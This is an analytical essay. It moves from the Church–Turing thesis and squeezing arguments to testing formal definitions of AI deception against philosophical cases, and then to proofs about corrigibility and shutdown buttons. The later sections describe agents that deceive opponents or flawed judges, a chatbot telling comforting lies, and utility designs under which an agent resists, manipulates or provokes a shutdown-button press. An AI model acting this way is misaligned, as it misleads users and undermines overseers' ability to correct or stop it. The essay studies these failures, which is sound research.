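Turing's theorem concerns effective methods, also called mechanical ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), an effective method has a finite number of exact instructions and gives its result after a finite number of steps. A person can in principle carry it out with only paper and pencil, without insight or ingenuity. Long multiplication is an example.

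We can show that a problem has an effective method by producing the method, without defining "effective method", but to show that it has none, we need a precise condition that every effective method would meet. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann called the decision problem for first-order logic the main problem of mathematical logic and expected someone to find a method for solving it. Turing's 1936 theorem, like an independent one by Alonzo Church, rules out such a method only if we accept the Church–Turing thesis, which states that a Turing machine can do whatever an effective method can. The converse is easy to show, since a person can follow a machine's program by rote.

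Turing defended the thesis by analysing what a human clerk does when calculating. The clerk writes symbols in squares on paper. There can be only finitely many kinds of symbol, because with infinitely many, some would be too alike to tell apart. The clerk can take in only a limited number of squares at a glance and can shift attention only a limited distance at a time. The clerk's next step depends only on the symbols in view and the clerk's current "state of mind", of which there are finitely many. Turing then showed that a machine with a tape can imitate any such clerk. If the clerk looks at ten squares at once, for example, the machine can read them one at a time and keep track of what it has read.

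Gödel later objected that a mind keeps developing, so the number of its states might grow without limit during a calculation. The logician Stephen Kleene replied that one mathematician must be able to explain an algorithm completely to another before anyone uses it. Boker and Dershowitz (2022), in *What is the Church-Turing Thesis?*, describe this as the common response. Kleene's reply seems right for the decision problem, because Hilbert was not asking for a method that depended on insights nobody had yet had. Turing also showed how to do without states of mind, by having the clerk follow a written note that explains how to carry out one step and write the next note.

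### When independent definitions agree

Church's definition was very different from Turing's. It used the lambda calculus, a system for computing by repeated substitution. Church and Kleene proved that the functions definable in this system are exactly the recursive functions, which have a separate definition. Turing proved that his machines compute exactly these functions too. Later definitions by Emil Post, Andrey Markov and others also give the same functions.

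This is evidence for the thesis, but Kreisel asked "what excludes the case of a systematic error?" If one definition is too narrow, so are all the definitions equivalent to it. Logicians had already seen a plausible definition fail. In the 1920s some thought that the primitive recursive functions might be all the computable ones. These are, roughly, the functions computable with loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before each loop starts. Equations and computer programs give equivalent definitions of this class, but both definitions leave out functions that a clerk could compute.

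Not every function that a clerk can compute is primitive recursive. The definitions of all the primitive recursive functions of one number can be listed, which gives the functions p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on. Let d(n) = pₙ(n) + 1. A clerk can compute d(n) by finding the nth definition, applying it to n and adding 1. But d differs from p₇ when n is 7, and from every other function on the list in the same way, so it isn't primitive recursive.

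The same method doesn't work against Turing's definition. If we list the programs of all Turing machines, the nth program may run forever when given n, and then d(n) has no value. No machine can identify all the programs that run forever, so we can't avoid this by removing them first. Because this method exposed the earlier mistake, its failure here is more reassuring than another equivalent definition would be, though it doesn't rule out every systematic error.

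Gödel's reaction also suggests that agreement wasn't the main reason for accepting the thesis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he found Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory" and was convinced only by Turing's. Turing's analysis explains why a further method is unlikely to be found, since anyone who proposes one has to say which of the clerk's limits it exceeds and how a person could still follow it by rote. The 1938 edition of Hilbert and Ackermann's book no longer contained their prediction that a decision method would be found.

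However, the result is about what people can do by rote, and a machine might conceivably do more. The definitions that agreed were all meant to capture effective methods, so their agreement isn't evidence about what every possible physical device could compute.

### Attempts to prove the thesis

Several logicians have tried to turn Turing's analysis into a proof by stating its assumptions as axioms. Wilfried Sieg's axioms describe a clerk who can recognise only a bounded number of configurations and can change only those. Turing's student Robin Gandy wrote axioms for machines, including machines with any number of parts working at once. He justified the axioms by assuming a lower limit on the size of atoms and an upper limit on the speed of signals. Sieg and Gandy each proved that nothing satisfying their axioms can compute more than a Turing machine.

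Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *A Natural Axiomatization of Computability and Proof of Church’s Thesis*, make no assumption about who or what carries out an algorithm. An algorithm moves from state to state, its states can be mathematical structures of any kind, and each step depends on only a bounded part of the current state. A further axiom allows only plainly computable operations in the initial state. Without it, a procedure could count as an algorithm even if it looked up in a single step whether a program will ever stop.

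Smith's *Squeezing Church's Thesis Again* (2010) gives a squeezing argument instead. His S is the class of recursive functions, which a clerk can clearly compute. For N he uses a very generous notion of a procedure that Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Uspenskii developed in the 1950s. Turing's conditions might be too strict, since people who calculate by hand add sheets and throw away old ones, while his machine's tape has a fixed shape. Kolmogorov and Uspenskii's procedures work on a network of cells, and a single step can replace a whole patch of the network with a different one. Each procedure needs only a finite list of instructions, a finite alphabet, and fixed limits on the connections from each cell, the size of the patch and the distance to the next patch.

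These limits can be as large as we like, so a patch could be the size of a galaxy. Many of the procedures are far beyond any clerk, but this doesn't matter, because N only has to be a necessary condition. A method falls outside N only if it breaks one of the limits, for example by requiring the clerk to take in more and more at a glance as the work goes on. A person of fixed abilities can't follow such a method.

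The third line is a theorem. We can code each state of the network as a number, and because each step changes only a bounded patch by fixed rules, ordinary arithmetical functions can calculate the code for every step. We then find the procedure's result by searching for the first step at which it has stopped and decoding the answer. A function defined by such a search is recursive, so everything that is N is S.

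### Whether these are proofs

In *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory* (2016), a contribution to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Timothy Chow objects that only part of a squeezing argument is mathematical. Mathematicians can prove things about any precise set that contains S and lies within N. But to draw a conclusion about the informal notion, they must also accept that such a set represents it faithfully, which no theorem establishes. The axiomatic proofs face the same problem. Dershowitz and Gurevich's theorem never mentions effective calculability, so it supports the thesis only if their axioms describe effective calculability correctly. Boker and Dershowitz report the complaint that such proofs only shift the dispute from the thesis to the axioms.

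Their defenders answer that every proof starts from something unproved. The logician Elliott Mendelson pointed out that textbooks routinely prove the easy half of the thesis, that people can compute every recursive function, even though this half involves the same informal notion. The argument that d is computable but not primitive recursive is also accepted as a proof. So an informal notion can appear in a convincing proof, but Chow is right that a proof checker could certify only the formal part. Turing said of a closely related claim that "Propaganda is more appropriate to it than proof", because the claim is somewhere between a theorem and a definition.

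The squeeze still makes the bridge premise easier to defend. The direct claim that the recursive functions are exactly the computable ones is wrong if even one recursive function isn't computable or one computable function isn't recursive. The squeeze replaces it with two claims that have a wide margin for error, one about functions a clerk can obviously compute and one about limits a clerk obviously has.

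### Open texture

In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann used the term "open texture" for the possibility that unforeseen cases will arise that a word's past use doesn't settle. If what looked like a cat grew to a gigantic size, we might not know whether to still call it a cat. In *Computability, Proof, and Open-Texture* (Shapiro, 2006), the philosopher Stewart Shapiro applies the idea to computability. On his view, the notion of computability wasn't fully determinate in the 1930s, and the work of Turing and others helped to sharpen it.

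Smith's questions about the word "computable" support this. Must we be able to finish the computation with the time and paper we actually have? Does it matter what machines could do? Ordinary usage doesn't settle these questions, and logicians decided to ignore limits on time and paper. This decision is harmless for an impossibility theorem, because if no method works with unlimited time, none works within a lifetime. It matters more for positive results, since a "computable" function may take billions of years to compute.

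Another decision, whether a single method must work for every case, does affect the impossibility theorem. The standard notion requires a single method, but the logician László Kalmár was willing to call a function effectively calculable if each value could be calculated somehow, even by different methods. Turing's theorem doesn't show that there is any particular formula whose validity people could never settle, and Turing noted that new methods might keep yielding further digits of a number that no single method can compute. So someone who accepts Kalmár's notion can't use the theorem to conclude that validity in first-order logic isn't effectively calculable. But Hilbert and Ackermann wanted a single method for all formulas, so the theorem does answer their question.

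In *Explication as a Three-Step Procedure*, De Benedetto (2021) argues that Carnap's two steps are too coarse to explain how Sieg's axioms differ from Dershowitz and Gurevich's, and proposes a three-step version that includes this informal sharpening. The intuitive notion of calculability can be sharpened into "computorability", based on Turing's analysis of a human clerk, or "algorithmability", based on Kolmogorov's analysis of algorithms. Sieg's axioms make the first exact, and Dershowitz and Gurevich's make the second exact. Both routes lead to the same functions, but someone disputing the thesis would have to attack them in different places.

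### Same functions, different meaning

Even if the thesis is true, Turing's definition might not give the meaning of "computable". In *Church’s Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, Rescorla accepts the thesis but argues that Turing machines don't explain what it is to compute a function of numbers. A machine only turns strings of marks into other strings, so we also need a notation that assigns a number to each string.

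Suppose we number all the formulas of first-order logic. Let strings with an even number of strokes stand for the numbers of the valid formulas, in increasing order, and strings with an odd number of strokes for the rest. A machine can then "decide" whether a formula is valid by checking whether its string has an even number of strokes. This doesn't refute Turing's theorem, because nobody could use the notation without already knowing which formulas are valid. But to exclude the notation, we have to require that people can compute which number a string stands for, and this uses the notion of computing a number to explain that same notion.

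We could choose one ordinary notation, such as a row of n strokes for the number n. This gives the right functions, but Rescorla objects that computing with Roman numerals is also computing, so no single notation can be part of the concept. His objection would matter to a philosopher who wanted to know what people mean by "compute", but it matters less to someone who wants to apply a theorem. The decision problem is whether a method exists, and the answer is the same in every notation that people can actually compute with.

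### Trying the method on harm and deception

A squeeze needs a sufficient condition and a necessary condition that people accept before they see the theorem, and everything that meets the necessary condition must also meet the sufficient one. The description of a clerk leaves open many details, such as how many symbols there are and how much the clerk can see at once, but changing them doesn't change which functions the clerk can compute. The method therefore works only for notions whose remaining vagueness doesn't affect what they apply to.

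| Informal notion | Sufficient condition | Necessary condition | What lies between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order validity | Derivable by the usual rules | True in every model | Nothing, by the completeness theorem |
| Computable by a clerk | Recursive | Computable by Kolmogorov and Uspenskii's procedures | Nothing, by Smith's third line |
| Heap | At least a million grains | At least two grains | 1,500 grains |
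| Deception | A lie that the hearer believes | Contributing to a false belief | An honest forecast that turns out wrong |

Harm passes this test in a small enough domain. Suppose the only alternative to treatment 2 in the medical example is no treatment, and the only bad outcome is death. If the treatment kills someone, it harms them, provided we agree that the heart attack harmed Batman. If it harms someone, they die after taking it. In the model, everyone who dies after taking the treatment dies of an allergic reaction to it, so it harms exactly the 20 allergic patients.

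The argument doesn't extend to treatment 1, because whether it harms the patients whom treatment 2 would have saved depends on what we compare it with, whereas the number of symbols a clerk may use doesn't affect what the clerk can compute. Outside medicine even the first line is doubtful, since many people would say that Alice didn't harm Bob if she shot him to spare him from being tortured to death. A squeezing argument for harm in general would need a single answer to such cases, and there are rival definitions because people don't agree on one.

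Deception has a similar gap. We can narrow it by making the necessary condition also require that the speaker meant to mislead, which excludes the honest forecaster. We can also widen the sufficient condition to cover true statements meant to mislead, such as a seller's statement that a car had a careful owner when it also had four careless ones. Neither change settles the case of a seller who says nothing about the rust under the paint and hopes the buyer won't look. Some people would call this deception and others wouldn't, so any sufficient condition that includes it, or necessary condition that excludes it, assumes an answer to the dispute that the squeeze was supposed to settle.

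## Testing a definition against cases: deception

No squeezing argument works for deception, because people disagree about cases such as the seller who doesn't mention the rust. We can still list cases, apply a definition to each one, and compare the results with people's judgments. Where they differ, the definition is too broad or too narrow, and we can use the direction of the error to work out which theorems we can no longer rely on.

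The definition tested here comes from *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* by Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), who later developed it with Tom Everitt. Much research in this area gives no formal definition of deception. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) reports that an earlier review of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games found none in 39 per cent of them.

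### Belief and intention defined by behaviour

Ward and colleagues start from the philosopher Thomas Carson's view that to deceive people is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that one doesn't hold oneself. They make this precise in a structural causal game, which is a structural causal model with several agents, each of which makes decisions and tries to maximise its own utility. Agent S deceives agent T about a proposition φ if

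1. S intends to bring about T's decision,
2. T believes φ, and φ is false, and
3. S does not believe φ.

People dispute whether artificial systems have beliefs or intentions, so the paper defines both by behaviour. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it knew φ was true and would have acted differently had it known φ was false. An agent intends to influence something if that is its reason for acting, meaning it would have acted differently had the effect already been achieved.

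The main example is a war game between two players, S and T. S is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only S knows which. S defends or retreats, then T sees what S did and decides whether to attack. T wants to attack only if S is weak. S gets 2 for not being attacked and 1 for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak. In one equilibrium, S always defends and T attacks only if S retreats.

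Suppose S is weak but defends. T holds back, just as it would if it knew that S was strong, and it would have attacked had it known that S was weak. So T falsely believes that S is strong. S's intention in defending when weak is only to prevent an attack. Always defending gives S an average utility of 2.9, while the honest policy of retreating when weak gives 2.8, but the honest policy would give 3 if T were certain not to attack. S doesn't believe that it is strong, because it would defend whatever it knew about its strength. All three clauses of the definition hold, so S deceives T.

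Ward and colleagues also check two cases that shouldn't count as deception. In the first, a submarine crew honestly reports where a minefield is, but noise garbles the message and misleads another crew. This isn't deception because the sender never intended the false belief. In the second, a tennis umpire who sees the ball correctly 99 per cent of the time wrongly calls it in. This isn't deception either, because the umpire believed the call and would have called the ball out had he known it was.

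### Results that rely on the definition

The 2023 paper took its account of intention from Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner. On their account, an agent that sets out to influence something intends the best outcome that might result. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample. A video recommender earns a reward whenever the user watches. The best possible outcome is that the user falls asleep with the app running. The recommender can't bring this about, yet the old account implies that it intends only this. On the 2024 definition, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would make some other action just as good for it. The recommender then intends the user to watch, but only when its choice of video affects whether the user does.

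The 2024 paper proves two results about diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. First, if an agent intends an outcome, a path of arrows leads from its decision to the outcome and on to its utility. Second, for any diagram with such a path, one can choose effects and probabilities so that the agent intends the outcome. The diagram alone can therefore rule out an intention but can't establish one.

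If we hold T's policy fixed, this implies that S can deceive T only if a path leads from S's decision through T's decision to S's utility. The definition of belief adds the condition that T cannot observe whether φ is true, because if T could, it would already be acting on the truth. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022) proved a similar result in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, that no agent has an incentive to signal a fact to someone who already observes it. They used an earlier definition that mentions neither belief nor intention.

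*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) used the three clauses to train agents in two small games. One was the war game. In the other, S sees a number from 0 to 2 and sends T a signal, then T bets on the number. S usually gains when T bets correctly, but one time in ten it gains more if T bets on the next number up (0 follows 2).

| Training method | War game | Betting game |
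|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | Deceptive | Deceptive |
| Removing S's influence on T during training | Best honest policy | Not deceptive, but learns nothing useful |
| Rejecting any policy that meets the three clauses | Best honest policy | Best honest policy |

In the betting game, S can gain only by influencing T, so an agent that can't influence T has nothing to learn. The last method, shielding, avoids this problem by checking each new policy in every possible situation and adopting it only if it never deceives. These checks are feasible in games this small, but Sahbane and colleagues note that they could become intractable in realistic ones.

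The 2024 paper also tested larger systems for intention by guaranteeing an outcome and checking whether the system then behaved differently. The CoinRun agent kept running even with a coin in front of it, so it had not intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in varied places changed course. OpenAI's older model GPT-4 told a user with a suspected heart attack to call for help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was already coming, it advised him to chew an aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 had intended to get him an ambulance.

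The test also failed in a case where GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. More plausibly, GPT-4 refused because the extra sentence made it clearer what the text was about.

### Seven cases

The table compares the 2023 definition with the positions that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) surveys.

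| Case | The definition | Philosophers | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lie that the hearer believes | Deception, if the hearer acts on it | Deception | Too narrow for lies that affect no decision |
| A misleading truth | Deception | Deception, but usually not a lie | None |
| Silence about a relevant fact | Deception, if the silence serves the speaker's aim | Divided | Too broad if allowing a false belief isn't deceiving |
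| A successful bluff in a game | Deception | Deception, if it convinces the opponent | Too broad if the opponent merely plays the odds |
| An honest error | Usually not deception | Many say it isn't, some that it is | Too broad for speakers who would have said the same anyway |
| A lie that the hearer disbelieves | Usually not deception | A lie, but not deception | Too broad if the hearer acts on it regardless |
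| A system trained to please a flawed judge | Deception | Divided | Too broad if deceivers must think that what they say is false |

Under the definition, we identify a person's beliefs from their decisions, so we can't identify a false belief in someone who has nothing to decide. One of the encyclopedia's examples is telling a dying person whatever he or she needs to hear to die in peace. If the person believes it, this is deception, though kindly meant, but it doesn't meet the definition. A modeller could add a decision, such as whether to send for a relative, but whether the case counted as deception would then depend on what the modeller chose to include.

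As an example of a misleading truth, suppose John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and she replies that he has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she went out with him last night. The three clauses don't require her words to be false, so Mary deceives John if she answers this way to stop him from leaving her. We should test any truthfulness condition, including the one in Aran Nayebi's framework for corrigible agents, by checking whether it rules out Mary's reply.

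Under this definition, the silent seller also deceives the buyer. If the sale were guaranteed, he could just as well mention the rust, so he keeps quiet in order to sell. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan agree that one can deceive by allowing a false belief to continue, but most of the definitions in the encyclopedia require the deceiver to cause the belief. A harder case is hiding a newspaper so that your brother doesn't learn of an earthquake and cancel his holiday. He has never wondered whether there was an earthquake, so some philosophers would say you kept him ignorant without deceiving him. But he acts as though he knew there had been no earthquake, so by the behavioural test he believes there was none.

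When beliefs come in degrees, the definition can count someone as believing a claim she only thinks is likely. Suppose a poker pot holds 100 chips and you bet another 100 on a weak hand. Your opponent must put in 100 for a chance to win 200, which is worthwhile only if you are bluffing more than one time in three. She thinks you bluff one time in four, so she folds. She would also fold if she knew your hand was strong, so by the definition she believes it is, although she would say she folded because of the odds. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that treating belief as all or nothing may be less precise than measuring it by degree.

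Philosophers who disagree about bluffs mostly disagree about whether they are lies. Carson argues that when two hardened negotiators misstate their highest offers, and each knows the other is doing so, neither is lying, because neither guarantees the truth of what he says. Roy Sorensen calls such statements bald-faced lies. If neither negotiator is misled, there is no deception under the 2023 definition, whether Carson or Sorensen is right about lying.

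The definition handles the umpire's honest error correctly, but it fails on a slightly different case. Suppose a salesman says that a car's brakes are sound and sincerely thinks so, but he is wrong. He is also unscrupulous, and would have said the same thing if he had known the truth. In the behavioural sense of belief, he therefore doesn't believe that the brakes are sound, and the definition counts him as a deceiver even though he said what he thought.

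When the hearer disbelieves a lie, philosophers generally say that the speaker lied but didn't deceive, because "deceive", unlike "lie", implies success. The definition gives the same result unless the hearer acts as if the lie were true. For example, a shop assistant may doubt a customer's story but give him a refund because the shop's rules require proof before she can refuse. She does what she would do if she knew the story was true, and she would refuse if she knew it was false, so under the definition she believes it.

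### A flawed judge

Suppose an engineer who misses subtle bugs trains a system to say whether code is correct by rewarding the answers he agrees with. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that if a judge, such as this engineer, makes mistakes during training that follow a pattern a system can learn, every system that performs optimally in all circumstances will report what the judge thinks rather than what the system itself believes. If the judge makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a system that reports what the judge thinks, unless the training somehow favours honest systems over equally capable ones.

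When this system calls faulty code correct and the engineer uses it, the 2023 definition counts this as deception, at least under the newer account of intention. The system intends to get the engineer's approval, because an honest answer would be just as good for it if that approval were guaranteed. It also doesn't believe the code is correct, because it would have given the same answer had it known about the bug.

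Philosophers disagree about a similar case. Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe, but he convinces Gertrude that it is, and it turns out to be dangerous. Under the traditional definition, he doesn't deceive her, because he doesn't believe the bridge is unsafe. Under a version Carson offers, he does, because it is enough that he doesn't believe the bridge is safe. The 2023 definition also counts Michael's act as deception, but it is broader than Carson's version because it includes a system that looked for bugs, found none and would have said "correct" anyway.

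Friedl and colleagues avoid this by defining honesty through the system's own model of the world. An answer is honest if it is the most probable one according to that model, given what the system has observed. The system that looked for bugs and found none therefore answered honestly. But applying this definition requires knowing what the system believes, and they point out that developers may have no direct access to that.

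### Which results the mismatches affect

Results that rule out deception are mainly at risk from cases that the definition is too narrow to include. For example, a companion chatbot that earns a reward when its user feels better might well learn to tell comforting lies. A path leads from its messages through the user's mood to its reward, but the path doesn't pass through any of the user's decisions, so the path condition implies that the chatbot can't deceive the user. Removing the chatbot's influence on the user's decisions wouldn't prevent the lies, and shielding wouldn't detect them.

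The broad errors don't damage results of this kind, but they matter when researchers report that a system is deceptive. In the war game, T is 90 per cent sure that S is strong before S does anything. S always defends, so T learns nothing from seeing it defend and remains 90 per cent sure. A weak S therefore only fails to correct a false belief that T already had, which it could have done by retreating. Many philosophers count this as deception, but someone who requires a new belief, or more than 90 per cent confidence, would not.

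The betting game is a clearer case of deception. T starts with a one-third chance of guessing the number and is 90 per cent sure after the signal. When S misreports the number, the signal itself gives T the false belief. The result that untrustworthy policies emerge without a safeguard is therefore more convincing in this game.

The broad errors also don't affect the theorem that any suitable diagram allows an intention. Its proof uses an example in which the agent's utility depends entirely on the outcome, and the outcome depends entirely on the agent's decision. It is hard to deny that such an agent intends the outcome.

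### Definitions for language models since 2023

Researchers have since proposed several definitions of deception for language models, and these definitions classify the same cases differently. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) calls an output deceptive if it conveys the opposite of a truth available to the model and would serve the model's instructions if a credulous recipient acted on it. No real person has to believe the output, so a lie that everyone sees through can count. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) also does not require the deception to succeed. It defines deception as a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false. A system that had no view about the code would not count as deceptive under this definition, just as Michael does not under the traditional one.

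*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) defines deception most broadly. It separates behavioural deception from strategic deception, which requires goals, and counts false factual claims, usually called hallucinations, as behavioural. Honest errors can therefore count as deception. This definition may suit a catalogue of everything that misleads users, but a high rate of deception in this sense wouldn't show that a model was trying to mislead anyone.

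*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) adds another useful case. One coin flip determines whether a program prints that it will or won't trade on insider information, and a second determines whether it prints that it will or won't admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it prints that it will trade and hide the fact. This output looks like a plan to deceive, but the program has no aims. The 2023 definition correctly classifies the program as not deceptive, because the coins would fall the same way whatever the user was going to do.

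Benchmarks need to exclude honest errors too. *DecepEval* (2026) contains 1,532 test items in 28 professional scenarios, and uses stated facts about each task to help tell deception from lack of ability. Each item has a neutral version and one that adds an inducement such as pressure or an incentive. Across nine leading models, the inducements increased deception, even in models that seldom deceived without them. Comparing the two versions also makes the exact definition matter less, since a definition that is somewhat too broad should inflate both rates. The comparison would still mislead if pressure also caused more honest mistakes and the benchmark counted them as deception.

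### How people use "lie" and "deceive"

Philosophers' verdicts may differ from those of other speakers, and experiments can check this. In 1981 the linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay studied three features of a typical lie: the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker intends to deceive. They asked people to judge stories with different combinations of these features, including the one about Mary and Valentino. The eight possible combinations give 19 pairs in which one story has every feature of the other and at least one more.

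According to a passage quoted by hellog (2016), a blog on the history of English, people compared stories in 19 pairs and always judged the one with more features of a typical lie to be more of a lie. Eighteen of the differences were significant at the 1 per cent level. The speaker's belief that the statement was false mattered most, then the intention to deceive, and then whether the statement was actually false. Turri and Turri explain that, on this view, people judge a statement by how closely it resembles a typical lie, and no single feature is necessary.

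If "lie" works like this, we can treat each threshold of resemblance as a way of making the word precise. An agent whose statements have none of the three features doesn't lie under any threshold. A proof that an agent never says what it believes to be false rules out the most important feature, but it still allows Mary's reply, which people may regard as something of a lie.

Later experiments tested whether a lie has to be false. Turri and Turri, in *The Truth about Lying* (2015), described someone who means to say something false but accidentally tells the truth. In their first experiment, nearly 80 per cent of participants called this a lie, and only 10 per cent called an honest but false statement a lie. Turri and Turri suspected that participants were adopting the speaker's point of view, or not distinguishing a lie from a failed attempt at one. When they changed the questions to allow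 for this, the results suggested that a lie does have to be false.

Wiegmann, Samland and Waldmann, in *Lying despite telling the truth* (2016), replied that these results can be explained by how people interpret questions in conversation. For example, people may choose an answer that mentions that the speaker failed because it describes more of what happened, not because they think the speaker didn't lie. Their three experiments supported the view that a true statement can be a lie. Chernak, Dietrich and colleagues (2021) maintained that a lie must be false, but *Does lying require objective falsity?* (2023) reported three further experiments suggesting that researchers had misinterpreted the evidence for that view.

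The dispute has little effect on the 2023 definition, because "lie" and "deceive" differ on this point. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his guards that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes this is false, but the comrade happens to be there. People may disagree about whether he lied, but he didn't deceive the guards about where the comrade was, since what they came to believe was true. Experiments on how people use "lie" therefore can't replace experiments on how they use "deceive".

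*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) proposes a measure of deception called belief misalignment and finds that it correlates more strongly with human judgements of deception than four earlier measures do. This correlation is a good reason to prefer belief misalignment as a description of what people call deceptive in dialogues like those tested, but it is weaker evidence about cases such as silent sellers or flawed judges.

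### Using experiments to choose a definition

Researchers could extend this test by following Schupbach's urn experiment, which compared formulas for explanatory power with people's judgements. They could describe the seven cases to many people, ask how deceptive each one is, and see which definition best predicts the answers. They would need several versions of each case, since the salesman and the umpire both make honest errors but the definition treats them differently.

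The philosophers Joshua Shepherd and James Justus proposed in 2015 that experiments can also help earlier, in clarifying the concept to be replaced. Coleman and Kay's study could help in this way with lying, because it shows that a definition that leaves out the speaker's belief would depart further from ordinary usage than one that leaves out falsity.

One objection is that a replacement needn't follow common usage, as the zoologists' concept of fish didn't. Engineers who use the three clauses to filter out bad policies during training may not care that most people wouldn't call the sincere salesman deceptive. They may even prefer a system that never says the brakes are sound when it would have said so even if it knew they weren't.

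The objection is correct about replacements, but it doesn't help a company that tells customers its chatbot provably never deceives them. Customers will take "deceive" in the ordinary sense, so the company needs to know whether they would count a comforting lie as deception, which it can find out by asking them.

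## Judging a guarantee: proofs about corrigibility and shutdown

A company might also want to tell customers that its AI system is provably corrigible, meaning roughly that it lets people correct it or shut it down. Several published theorems could seem to support this claim. They define their terms differently, so before relying on one we need to know what its definition covers and how much of its conclusion comes from its assumptions.

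### Two lists from one paper

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, introduced the notion. They worried that a system with mistaken goals would have a reason to resist correction, since it is more likely to achieve those goals if nobody changes them. Their paper contains two lists of conditions. The first, which we can call the general list, says that a corrigible agent does at least the following:

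1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It doesn't attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least tells the programmers.
4. It preserves their ability to correct or shut down the system, even as it creates new agents or modifies itself.

The other list, the button list, belongs to a simplified problem about an agent that maximises a utility function and has a shutdown button. The utility function should at least

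1. give the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button,
2. give it no incentive to prevent a press,
3. give it no incentive to press the button or cause a press,
4. give it an incentive to build other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too, and
5. otherwise make it pursue its normal goal.

Thorstad restates the general list in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Nayebi (2025) paraphrases the button list in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* and calls it the definition of corrigibility. Both restatements are close to the original, but Soares and colleagues didn't offer the button list as a definition. They described the shutdown problem as a small model for studying corrigibility, and said they were not yet sure what corrigible behaviour entails.

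Suppose a system runs a warehouse and its programmers are thinking of changing its goals. The table shows what each list implies about some things the system might do.

| Behaviour | General list | Button list |
|---|---|---|
| Lying so that the programmers leave its goals alone | Forbidden | Allowed, if the lie has nothing to do with the button |
| Noticing a broken smoke alarm and telling nobody | Forbidden | Allowed |
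| Talking the programmers out of pressing the button | Forbidden, if it manipulates them | Forbidden |
| Pressing its own button | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Obeying every correction but doing no useful work | Allowed | Forbidden |

The button list omits the general list's ban on manipulation that doesn't concern the button, its duty to look after other safety measures, and every kind of correction except shutdown. A proof that a system meets the whole button list therefore supports the claim "it is corrigible with respect to its shutdown button", but not "it is corrigible".

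### An agent that won't pay to influence the button

Soares and colleagues first tried giving the agent a fixed reward for shutting down when someone presses the button. Suppose its normal goal is worth 10 if nobody presses the button, shutting down is worth 4, and the chance of a press is 50 per cent. The agent expects 7. If it can reduce the chance of a press to 10 per cent by giving up 1 from its normal goal, it expects 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4, or 8.5, so it interferes. If shutting down is worth 20, the agent will instead give up some of its normal goal to provoke a press. They proved that rewards that are too low or too high always have these effects when such actions are available.

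They then adjusted the reward so that the agent always expects as much from being shut down as from carrying on. They proved that this agent shuts down after a button press and won't give up any of its normal goal to make a press more or less likely.

This proof doesn't show that the agent never manipulates anyone. Soares and colleagues had already warned that taking extra trouble to change the chance of a press is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. For example, an agent that takes extra trouble to make its successors corrigible may reassure the programmers and so make a press less likely, without manipulating them.

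The adjusted agent also interferes with the button in a way that the theorem doesn't cover. Suppose a coin is about to land, and the agent's normal goal is worth 10 on heads and 0 on tails, so just watching is worth 5 on average. But the agent can build a small arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, which is worth 10, and the adjustment makes a press worth 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, which the button list forbids. It also won't give up any value, however little, to make sure that the machines it builds can be shut down. The theorem supports the claim that the agent won't give up value to make a press more or less likely, which is weaker than the claim that it leaves the button alone.

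### Nayebi's five utilities

Nayebi proves that a different design meets the conditions on the button list. The proof uses a one-decision game in which an assistant and a human each see part of the situation. The assistant can send a message, and then it has three options: disable the off switch and act, propose the action and wait, or shut itself off. If it waits, the human either approves the action or switches the assistant off.

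The assistant has five utilities, in order of priority:

| Utility | What it rewards |
|---|---|
| U₁, deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting at once or shutting itself off |
| U₂, switch access | 0 if the switch is as likely to work as before, less if that changes |
| U₃, truthfulness | +1 if every sentence in its messages is true, −1 otherwise |
| U₄, low impact | 0 if its move leaves a set of other measures unchanged, down to −1 if it doesn't |
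| U₅, the task | Ordinary usefulness, between −B and B |

It maximises the weighted sum α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅, with weights that decrease from α₁ to α₅ and stay positive. Let c be the size of the smallest impact penalty above zero. The theorem requires

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅,

α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅, and

α₄ > (2B/c)α₅.

For example, if B is 1 and c is 0.5, the weights 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 meet all three conditions. If the assistant waits, the worst total it can get is 10 − 6 − 5 − 1, or −2. If it doesn't wait, the best is −10 + 6 + 1, or −3, so it always waits. Similar comparisons are meant to show that it never says anything false and never incurs an impact penalty. Within those limits, it does the task as well as it can.

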